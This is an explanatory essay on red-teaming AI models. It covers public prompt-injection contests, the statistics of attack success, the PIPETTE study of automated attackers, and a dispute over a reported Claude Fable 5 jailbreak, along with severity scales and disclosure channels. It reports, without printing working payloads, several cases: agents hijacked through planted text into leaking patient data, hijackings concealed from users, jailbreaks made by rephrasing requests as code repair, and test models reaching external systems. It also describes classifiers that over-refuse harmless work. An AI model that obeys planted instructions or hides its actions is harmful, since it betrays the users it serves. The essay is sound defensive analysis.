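A red team that replays known cases soon runs out of them. A company can get many more attacks by offering prizes to the public for breaking its models, or by training another model to attack them. Either method can produce thousands of successful attacks, but they could all exploit the same weakness, so a high total alone doesn't show that testing was thorough, though a vendor may cite it as evidence.

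### Contests open to anyone

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, took short turns attacking chatbots from several leading AI companies. Those chatbots mostly produced text, so the worst a visitor could usually get was a bad answer. Later contests have targeted agents.

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs some of the largest public contests on a website called the Arena, where people compete for prizes by getting models to break their rules. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalled that in the first competition, in September 2024, contestants often broke the weakest models within minutes and usually broke the best-protected ones within about a day (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

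In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest to attack AI agents. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models. Competitors tried to cause 44 harmful behaviours, released in four waves, and shared $171,800 in prizes. According to The Decoder, nearly 2,000 people took part, and every system broke its own security rules at least once. In one scenario, an agent revealed another patient's height, weight and diagnoses.

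1. Who is the attacker? Anyone who can get text to the healthcare agent.
2. What do they want? Somebody else's medical details.
3. What can they reach? The text the agent reads. They can't open the records themselves.
4. Which assumption do they break? That an agent with access to every record will follow the rules about who may see them.
5. What harm follows? A stranger learns a patient's diagnoses.

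About one attempt in 29 succeeded, and the prizes came to less than $3 per success. That is very cheap by the standards of security testing, but the total doesn't show how many of the 62,000 successes used the same trick.

### Attacks that work on more than one model

An attack that works on one model may also work on others. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the contest's results, Zou said that 15% to 50% of the attacks transferred to different models.

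A later Arena contest drew more than 400 people, who made over 250,000 attempts to plant instructions for agents running on 13 models and succeeded against every model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the data. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, while attacks that beat weaker models were less likely to work on more robust ones. Some families of attack worked across many models and scenarios, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions.

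A success against a robust model is therefore more useful to a tester, because it probably exposes a flaw in several other models. Such successes count for little in a simple total, because most successes come from weak models. In an Arena contest in November 2026, people broke Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an NVIDIA model, in 11.4% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3%. If both models had faced the same number of attempts, NVIDIA's would have contributed 38 times as many successes.

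In the same contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 successes, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Only 1,179 of them succeeded at all. They averaged 133 successes each and probably didn't invent a new technique for every one. Gray Swan also counts each message as an attempt, so a conversation that succeeds on its tenth message adds nine failures to the total. The resulting success rate of 2.8% can't be compared with the rate from a contest that counts whole conversations.

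### What the $300,000 contest asked for

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with its largest competition so far, which offered $300,000 for indirect prompt injections. Competitors could plant their text in places such as web pages and forum posts. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes, and the organisers planned new scenarios every week until 2 November.

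This takes more skill than arguing with a chatbot, because the competitor has to understand the agent's tools and set up the attack in the right place. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking models.

The rules also require a person to direct each agent. Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that does things it shouldn't. The company builds simulated environments for the contests, tests them for ways to escape, and monitors the agents for signs of escape. These precautions seem necessary after the incidents earlier in 2026 in which models under test reached external systems.

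### Fifteen tries

Gray Swan uses attacks from the Arena to build benchmarks, and in December 2026 it published results for dozens of models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica, a news site, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on indirect prompt injection, where attackers compromised it within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes this measure as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks, so it doesn't show the effect of repeating the same attack.

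The calculation for the shop's fraudster, who sent the same email 200 times, works for any number of tries. If each of *k* tries has the same chance of success, *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Over 15 tries, Nemotron's 94.3% would mean a success rate of about 17% per try, and Argon's 2.3% would mean about 0.16%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 tries against Argon would have roughly an 80% chance of success. This estimate relies on two assumptions that are probably false, but if it were right, it would be alarming for a company whose agent reads a thousand emails a day.

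The older figures for Claude Opus 4.5 that Narisetty and colleagues cited show the problem with assuming that every attempt is equally likely to work. They come from another Gray Swan benchmark, which The Decoder describes in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Tries | Measured success | What the formula predicts from the first row | Success per try that the measurement would imply |
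|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 1.0% |

If the formula were right, the last column would be constant. It falls because the scenarios vary in difficulty. The attacker soon succeeds in the easy ones, and more tries achieve little in the hard ones.

These figures fit much better if an attack has a 7.5% chance of working in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The success rates would then be 4.7% after one try, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures might fit as well, so this doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios were safe. But it means that Argon's 2.3% might hardly rise after 1,000 tries if nearly all of the successes came from a few weak scenarios.

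Success can also rise faster than the formula predicts, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next try. In Google DeepMind's tests with cooperating agents, agents running on Argon broke Argon in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 queries. At a constant rate, they would have succeeded in about 26 scenarios within 320 queries, but they succeeded in 34. A difference like this is expected if attackers learn, though chance could explain some of it.

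Those tests are also a reason not to treat 2.3% as Argon's general failure rate. The tracker's attacks come from earlier contests and share the weakness Nasr and colleagues saw in fixed attack lists, whereas DeepMind's attackers adapted theirs to Argon. The two tests also used different scenarios, so the results don't conflict.

A failed message can help an attacker even within a single conversation. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports tests on 15 models. Depending on the model, single messages succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time, and longer conversations 7.89% to 88.30%. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from 18.1% with single messages to 73.3% with conversations. But Amazon's three Nova models resisted conversations better than single messages. The models also ranked differently on the two tests, so a company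 can't assume a ranking from one holds for the other.

### Who pays for the scores

Gray Swan (2026) says it funds its public tests itself, keeps full control of the findings and has a policy against conflicts of interest. It keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. It also tests unreleased models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped pay for the October contest.

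This doesn't make the scores wrong. NVIDIA helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, and its model still came last on the prompt injection benchmark, which NVIDIA did not help develop. However, developers who hire Gray Swan may have already fixed weaknesses like the ones its benchmarks test. Those fixes would be real improvements, but they would make the models' scores a poorer guide to how the models handle an unfamiliar attack.

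### When a larger collection made a weaker defence

Companies use successful attacks for scoring, and also to train agents to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tool that finds the most attacks also produces the best training material.

The researchers began with two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both use reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, which writes planted instructions and is rewarded whenever the target agent carries them out. The target was Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download. Each of the 560 practice tasks combined a user's request with an attacker's goal. PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and collected 4,282.

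The researchers then trained a copy of the agent on each collection and tested both copies on 40 different tasks. They used three kinds of attack that the agents hadn't seen, two of which could revise the text over about 250 tries, and recorded whichever kind did best. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection carried out the attacker's instructions in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's did so in 11, according to Zorz's (2026) conversion of the percentages in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

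He and colleagues repeated the comparison with another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with supervised fine-tuning, in which the agent copies examples of correct behaviour instead of learning from rewards. They also tested their own attacking tool, part of a system called PIPETTE. The table gives the number of tasks out of 40 in which the trained agent still obeyed the attacker.

| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
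|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but two of those three gaps are only one or two tasks. On Llama, the two collections were nearly the same size (1,783 attacks from PISmith and 1,671 from RL-Hammer), so those setups hardly test the effect of size. The evidence that a bigger collection can do worse is therefore mostly the gap between 19 and 11. By a standard test that treats the results as two separate samples, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

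At the settings the researchers used, RL-Hammer also made more attempts than PISmith, about 32,000 compared with about 16,000. RL-Hammer succeeded less often, but it tried twice as many variations on each task, which might have helped it find a wider range of attacks.

Supervised fine-tuning seems to give the better defence in the table, but it made the agents worse at their work. Llama completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training and only about 16% after supervised fine-tuning on attacks from either published tool. An agent can be hard to hijack because it gives up whenever it reads something suspicious, but this also makes it of little use for ordinary work.

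### The same trick in new words

He and colleagues suggest that PISmith and RL-Hammer mostly repeated the same attacks. A tool that finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that it has already finished the user's task, can earn a reward by reusing it on the next task. Yun and colleagues had seen the same tendency in 2025. If the shop trained its refund agent on 7,000 emails that all claim a manager has approved the payment, the agent might still obey an email that lists the refund as one of the agent's unfinished tasks.

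Both tools encourage variety, but their methods focus on wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that the attacker could satisfy its variety measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith encourages its attacker to explore, but less so once enough attacks succeed, which is roughly when the attacker has found a trick worth repeating.

To measure techniques instead of words, PIPETTE follows these steps:

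1. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. Software reduces the descriptions to a list of up to 32 recurring techniques. One attack can combine several.
3. Another language model rates how fully the listed techniques explain a new attack, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.
4. The attacking model earns a bonus of success × (1 − rating), where success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't.
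5. After every 25 rounds of training, the software rebuilds the list and keeps what it has already learned.

A working attack rated 1 gets no bonus, and one rated 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.8. A failed attack gets nothing, however original, so the attacking model can't get the bonus by writing nonsense. Keeping the old techniques stops the model from dropping one for a while and then getting the bonus for it again.

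The researchers used the same ratings to check their explanation, measuring how well the techniques in each tool's collection explained a set of attacks from elsewhere. On Qwen, the rating for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two rounds of updates to the list. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This supports the idea that the published tools had stopped finding new techniques that mattered. But nobody has checked the model that gives the ratings against human judgement, and He and colleagues don't claim that repetition is the only cause of the gap.

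### How far to trust the case for variety

Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the strongest defence in all four setups, usually by a clear margin. This result supports the value of variety more strongly than the comparison between PISmith and RL-Hammer counts against the value of volume.

The test still isn't clean, because PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen. That is only 16% more than PISmith, so size alone seems unlikely to explain a fall from 19 tasks to 8. A more plausible rival explanation is that PIPETTE's attacker worked on twelve tasks in each round of training, while the other two worked on four, which would have exposed PIPETTE's to a wider range of situations. A fairer experiment would give every tool the same tasks and number of attempts, then train on equal-sized samples from each collection.

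The researchers chose the 40 test tasks because simple attacks had already worked on an untrained Qwen3-4B, so 19 out of 40 is a stress-test result, not an estimate of how often the agent would fail in general. The models that learned from these collections were also small, and larger ones might learn more or less from repetitive attacks.

PIPETTE's complete version also changes how the agent is trained. Before acting, the agent checks whether the latest text contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. He and colleagues tested this version on three models, including one with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The better of two adaptive attacks succeeded on 2.5% to 10% of the 40 tasks, compared with 17.5% to 92.5% before training. Qwen3-4B completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks after training.

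Those results are promising, but the attackers were small models that used standard instructions and had no information about PIPETTE's checks, whereas the paper's threat model assumes an attacker who knows the defence. MELON failed more often once Nasr and colleagues' attacker had a description of it, so PIPETTE needs the same test.

### Automated attackers inside the laboratories

AI companies also build attackers of this kind. He and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, as an example of using reinforcement learning to generate attacks for later training. Google DeepMind has used several methods to attack Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) includes example attacks from four of them, including TAP, which builds a tree of rewritten attacks and drops the weak branches. Using several methods is a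 crude way to get variety, since methods that search differently may get stuck in different places.

PIPETTE's attacker always faces the same untrained agent, so a trick that works once will keep working, and the researchers need a list of techniques to keep the attacker from repeating it. OpenAI's GPT-Red discourages repetition by training against defenders that are learning at the same time. Once the defenders learn to ignore a trick, it stops earning a reward, and the attacker has to look for another.

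This also tests the repaired agent, whereas a single round of attacks, like PIPETTE's, can't reveal weaknesses that appear only after training. He et al. leave further rounds to future work and note that a well-trained agent may defeat nearly every attack, leaving a new attacker too few successes to learn from. A company with more computing power can search for longer, but it might end up with an attacker and a defender that are good only at beating each other.

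The number of attacks a laboratory has generated is therefore less useful to a buyer than how many techniques the attacks used, how often each technique worked, and whether the most recent attacks included any new ones. Cisco recommends that developers publish a success rate for every strategy, such as role play or splitting a request into parts, because models differ widely in which ones they resist. If the last thousand successful attacks used no new techniques, the tool may be stuck, or there may be little left to find. Trying a different tool or a human attacker is the obvious way to find out which.

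### What people still find

People often find new kinds of attack before automated tools do. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warns that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. Once somebody has described a technique, an automated tool can try it thousands of times.

Experience also helps attackers combine well-known techniques. In FAR.AI's tests, an expert's combinations became universal jailbreaks far more often than random ones did. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that they were also far more likely to work in three or more fields at once. Random search is a weak baseline, though, and the gap would be smaller against a tool that learns.

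Automated tools search only for what their scoring rule rewards. If the rule counts only whether the agent sends the money, an attack that the user notices scores as well as one that the user misses. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes how the later Arena contest asked people to hijack an agent and conceal the hijacking from the user. An automated attacker could pursue both goals, but only after somebody had thought of adding the second. EchoLeak's discoverers told Copilot not to mention their email without being asked to conceal the attack.

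EchoLeak also depended on a Teams service that would fetch web addresses for anyone who asked. PISmith, RL-Hammer and PIPETTE would have missed this flaw because it was in the software that displayed the reply, and they search for text that changes what an agent does in a simulated workplace. An agent with hacking tools might find such a flaw if its testers let it examine the whole system. Automated attackers miss these flaws partly because of the tasks researchers have set them, and may miss fewer as those tasks become broader.

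Human testing has limits. Nearly three-quarters of the competitors in November achieved nothing, and a company can't hold a contest every time it changes a model. Nasr and colleagues' competition was too uneven to settle how people and tools compare, and no good comparison has yet given both the same time, money and information.

Capable people may also become scarce. Fredrikson said the Arena's community of about 15,000 would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep its members interested. The new site has challenges for beginners, certificates, and a way for the best competitors to join paid tests. He thinks an undergraduate, even one from a non-technical field, could become fairly competent without years of experience.

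## Claude Fable 5: a reported jailbreak that took a model offline

After someone finds a jailbreak, someone else has to decide how serious it is and what to do about it. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and the model went offline for nearly three weeks.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against being used for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5's safeguards therefore kept Mythos 5's hacking skills from the public.

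Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker may be able to use, and in one case it wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, after learning of the researchers' report, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

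### Three accounts of one Friday

Anthropic's post gives the main dates but doesn't mention the company's conversations with officials before the order. Details of those conversations come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which relies mostly on unnamed sources.

| Date (2026, US Eastern time) | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Anthropic |
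| 11 June, night | Amazon calls administration officials to share its report | Unnamed sources |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model | An unnamed official |
| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An unnamed Anthropic source |
| 12 June, about 5.30 pm | The White House sends a letter imposing export controls | Axios |
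| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic |

According to Axios' sources, the government argued that Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. An administration official said other models weren't threats of this kind because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level or above would need to go through the administration. This suggests officials were worried about everything the underlying model could do, not only the flaws in Amazon's report.

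Amazon has said little in public. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. This suggests that officials approached Amazon, but Axios' sources say Amazon called the officials, as did at least five other companies that night and the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to avoid a shutdown. Axios doesn't explain why Amazon went to the government.

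A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times, and that the government hadn't objected. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and other staff spoke with the administration on the Friday. They argued that Amazon's jailbreak was fairly simple and didn't reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, and that other models could produce the same results.

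Sources on the two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic declined to act. According to the official, hours of talks failed to persuade the company to withdraw the model. Another unnamed source, familiar with the government's thinking, said Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated, and that none of this would have happened if the company had fixed it or paused access. The Anthropic source instead described the 1 pm call, in which the government cited a "national security threat" without giving further details.

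Both versions could be largely true. The 90 minutes ended at 2.30 pm and users kept their access until about 10 pm, so Anthropic missed the deadline. It is harder to say whether it should have met it. A company can't repair a flaw nobody has described to it, although it can switch off a model without knowing why. By the later conversations, Anthropic knew enough about the technique to argue that it was minor. Neither Axios nor Anthropic says when the company first saw the report, or whether Amazon told Anthropic before it called the government, as coordinated disclosure would normally require.

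### Whether attackers gained anything

The five questions have fairly simple answers until the last one.

1. Who is the attacker? Anyone with access to Fable 5. Amazon's researchers played the part.
2. What do they want? Flaws in software, and code that exploits them.
3. What can they reach? The model's prompt, including any code they ask it to read.
4. Which assumption do they break? That the safeguards will recognise a search for flaws however the user describes it.
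5. What harm follows? Almost none, according to Anthropic. A threat to national security, according to the government.

Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the researchers rephrased a red-teaming exercise as a request to repair code. This is hard for a safeguard to catch because a programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an honest request and a dishonest one could contain the same words.

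Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. It says that many could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-source Kimi K2.7. It also says that every model it tested could demonstrate how to exploit the one flaw, and the eight it names include Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If that is right, the jailbreak added almost no capability, since an attacker could have used one of the other models instead.

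Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reached a similar view after Anthropic shared Amazon's report with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Techzine also considered the jailbreak minor at most, though it admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

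But Anthropic compared the models only on the flaws in the report. The same technique might have found more flaws in harder software, where Fable 5's greater ability would matter, and Anthropic doesn't describe testing this. It also doesn't say how many attempts the weaker models had or how much the testers told them about where to look, and knowing roughly where a flaw is makes it much easier to find.

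The government's worry makes more sense if it was about what else might get through. If rewording a request worked once, somebody might reword a more dangerous request in the same way. Felten would probably have wanted Anthropic to fix the oddity even if nobody could show that it did damage. That is a good reason to improve the safeguards but a much weaker reason to cut off every user, particularly if several models that could find the same flaws were still available.

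### A fence set back from the cliff

The two sides also judged the jailbreak by different standards for what the safeguards should block. In a second post, published after Fable 5's return, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. It calls a request "dual use" if both attackers and defenders have good reasons to make it.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
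|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power grid | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to users it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
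| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

Mitchell (2026) says in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that these categories help to decide whether Fable 5 should allow, monitor or block a request. Penetration testing is in the second category because only the context separates it from a crime. The GTG-1002 group's operators exploited this by telling Claude that they were testing clients' defences, a claim that a classifier can't check.

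Finding vulnerabilities appears in two categories, depending on whether other models can find the same ones. This distinction is sensible for a person reviewing the results but difficult for a classifier to apply to a request, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

Anthropic handles this uncertainty with a "safety margin", meaning the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of a million requests are harmful. A classifier that blocks 1% of the harmless requests might miss five of the harmful ones. With a wider margin, it might block 3% and miss only one. The wider margin would stop four more harmful requests but also block about 20,000 more harmless ones.

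Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any of its earlier models. The company expected the extra refusals to frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

The margin affects what counts as a serious jailbreak. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds:

- A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers, but the request falls within the safety margin or is only ambiguously harmful.
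- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them.

The shop could create a similar margin by referring every refund request above £50 to its staff, even though it would tolerate the agent paying out £100. A customer who talks the agent into paying £70 has broken the rule, but the shop has lost no more than it was prepared to risk. The shop should still find out how the customer did it, because the same method might work for £700.

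Anthropic classes every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. It said at the time that nobody had found a universal one, and Fable 5 also withstood the tests in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The reasoning is sound as long as the line between minor jailbreaks and real harm is in the right place. But Anthropic draws that line itself, and a company in its position could make a jailbreak look minor by moving it.

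### The repair and its price

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safety classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It also says that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That praise would be surprising from a government that had just restricted the model, but it was Anthropic that reported it.

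The 99% figure applies to one technique. Anthropic doesn't say how many variations it tried or whether anyone adapted the technique to the new classifier. The second omission matters because adaptive attacks broke most of the twelve published defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks. The figure is evidence that the repair works against Amazon's prompt and similar ones, but it doesn't show how long a determined attacker would need to find another jailbreak.

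When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker using Amazon's technique might still get the answer from that weaker model unless its safeguards stopped them. This fits Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak gave attackers little. The repair therefore probably did more to reassure officials than to keep anyone from finding these flaws.

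The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic hasn't said by how much. For its weapons classifiers, it published the share of traffic that each version refused. Without a similar figure here, outsiders can't judge whether the fix justifies the additional false alarms. Anthropic says it will refine the classifier to reduce them.

### Scoring a jailbreak

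The dispute might have been shorter if both sides had already agreed how to rate a jailbreak, so Anthropic drafted a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The first two of its four axes measure what a jailbreak gives an attacker, and the other two measure how soon it could cause harm.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
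|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many tasks, targets or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability only, which scores zero | Many different tasks or targets |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
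| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation involve different kinds of expertise. Capability gain depends on whether the output helps a skilled hacker, while ease of weaponisation depends on whether the user must be skilled at prompting language models. A jailbreak that only an expert prompter can perform might still produce output that speeds up a professional hacker's work.

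An assessor adds up the four scores to get one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how easy or well known it is.

Because the scale adds the scores, a point for being easy to find counts as much as a point for capability gain. This could give a secret technique too low a total even if it exposed something terrible. Anthropic's remedy is to let judgement raise the level above the calculated one, but never lower it. An assessor might do so if:

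- one output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new and critical flaw in software that many people use;
- the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak;
- the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with another unsolved one.

A one-way rule makes sense because a developer has a reason to understate how badly its own model failed, but it restrains only the last step. The developer can still give a low score on each axis, and a zero for capability gain ends the calculation. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models were fair, Amazon's jailbreak would probably get that zero. An official who thought the technique could reach Mythos-level skills would give a different score. Anthropic and the official would still disagree, but they would know what to test.

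### The same answer, five years apart

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to record their activity, and it let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

In the example, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model and gets it to find the Log4Shell flaw. Anthropic first sets the example in December 2021 and assumes that no other tool or model can find the flaw. The jailbreak then gives attackers something new, so its capability gain is above zero and the assessor goes on to the other axes. If the technique finds only this one flaw, it scores zero for breadth. But the assessor could use judgement to raise the final level, because Log4Shell was a critical flaw in widely used software.

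Anthropic then imagines the same jailbreak today. The model gives the same answer, but Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it. The capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops and the level is CJS-0. The two cases score differently because the baseline, meaning what attackers can do without the jailbreak, has changed.

A severity rating therefore needs a date. A jailbreak that is critical in June may be unimportant by December because a weaker model can now do the same thing. A developer that ranks its repairs this way should periodically rescore old reports.

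Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak's score can fall even as the danger to the public grows. If several companies released models as capable as Mythos 5 with poor safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 would score zero, since attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The scale still suits its purpose, ranking individual jailbreaks for repair, but it doesn't measure the total risk from AI. A government that used it to decide when to intervene would need another measure too.

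0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scale that nearly reverses this logic. 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in AI systems, scores a jailbreak from 0 to 10 by how widely it works and how good the answers are:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

Each term runs from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with answers averaging 80% for quality, scores 6.95. A technique rates as more serious on this scale when it works on more companies' models, but it may rate as less serious on Anthropic's because attackers can get the same result elsewhere. 0DIN's score is useful for deciding how many companies need a warning, but it doesn't measure whether the answers would help anyone commit a crime.

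### From a company's draft to an industry's

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a framework for the same purpose. The Forum is a non-profit supported by AI companies. In the Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, its executive director names the six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The four factors that Kumari, in *Explained*, lists are close to Anthropic's:

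- capability gain, the new or restricted ability that the jailbreak unlocks;
- capability scope, which covers how broad or powerful that ability is;
- ease of deployment, or how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice;
- ease of discovery, or how easily others can find and reproduce it.

The clearest change in content is to the second factor. Anthropic's breadth axis covers how many tasks and targets a technique works on, while the Forum's version also includes power. That might help in rating a technique that does one thing extremely well, which Anthropic's draft could only handle by raising the level afterwards. "Ease of deployment" also seems slightly broader than "ease of weaponisation", though the two cover much the same thing.

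The change of ownership probably matters more. Anthropic wrote its draft just after a dispute in which a low rating would have helped it. The Forum represents several competitors, including OpenAI and Meta, which Anthropic hadn't named among its drafting partners. But these companies would still be rating models they sell. Kumari invited public comments until 21 December 2026 and says the Forum will test version 1.0 against different jailbreaks. The framework covers only cyber jailbreaks, so it doesn't apply when a model explains how to make a chemical weapon.

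Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) calls the Forum's system "CVSS-style". CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* examines two decades of experience with CVSS and similar systems for lessons about Anthropic's proposal. EchoLeak offers one such lesson. Microsoft and NIST gave it different CVSS scores, but using the same scale showed exactly where they disagreed.

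### Nowhere to send a jailbreak

A severity scale helps only if reports reach someone who will use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that most people who find a jailbreak have no good way to report it. Barton-Cooper has found and reported jailbreaks, and Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers, so they speak from experience but also have a stake in the issue.

Their first complaint is the lack of channels for reporting jailbreaks. In August 2026 they found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete one. For jailbreaks involving weapons, both companies ran bounty programmes that researchers had to apply to join. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where they had such programmes. SpaceXAI gave an email address for reporting problems with its models. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report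 a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Researchers may also worry about legal trouble. Looking for harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies, and the promises that protect people who report ordinary security flaws may not cover jailbreaks. A written record of a risk might also help somebody who later sues the developer, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this gives companies a reason to leave reports unanswered. The motive is plausible, but an unanswered email is weak evidence for it, since an understaffed team would also fail to reply.

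The second complaint is about confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's weapons bounty bars participants from disclosing any jailbreak outside the programme without its express consent, even after the flaw is fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. If a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, the researcher may not be free to warn the competitor. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

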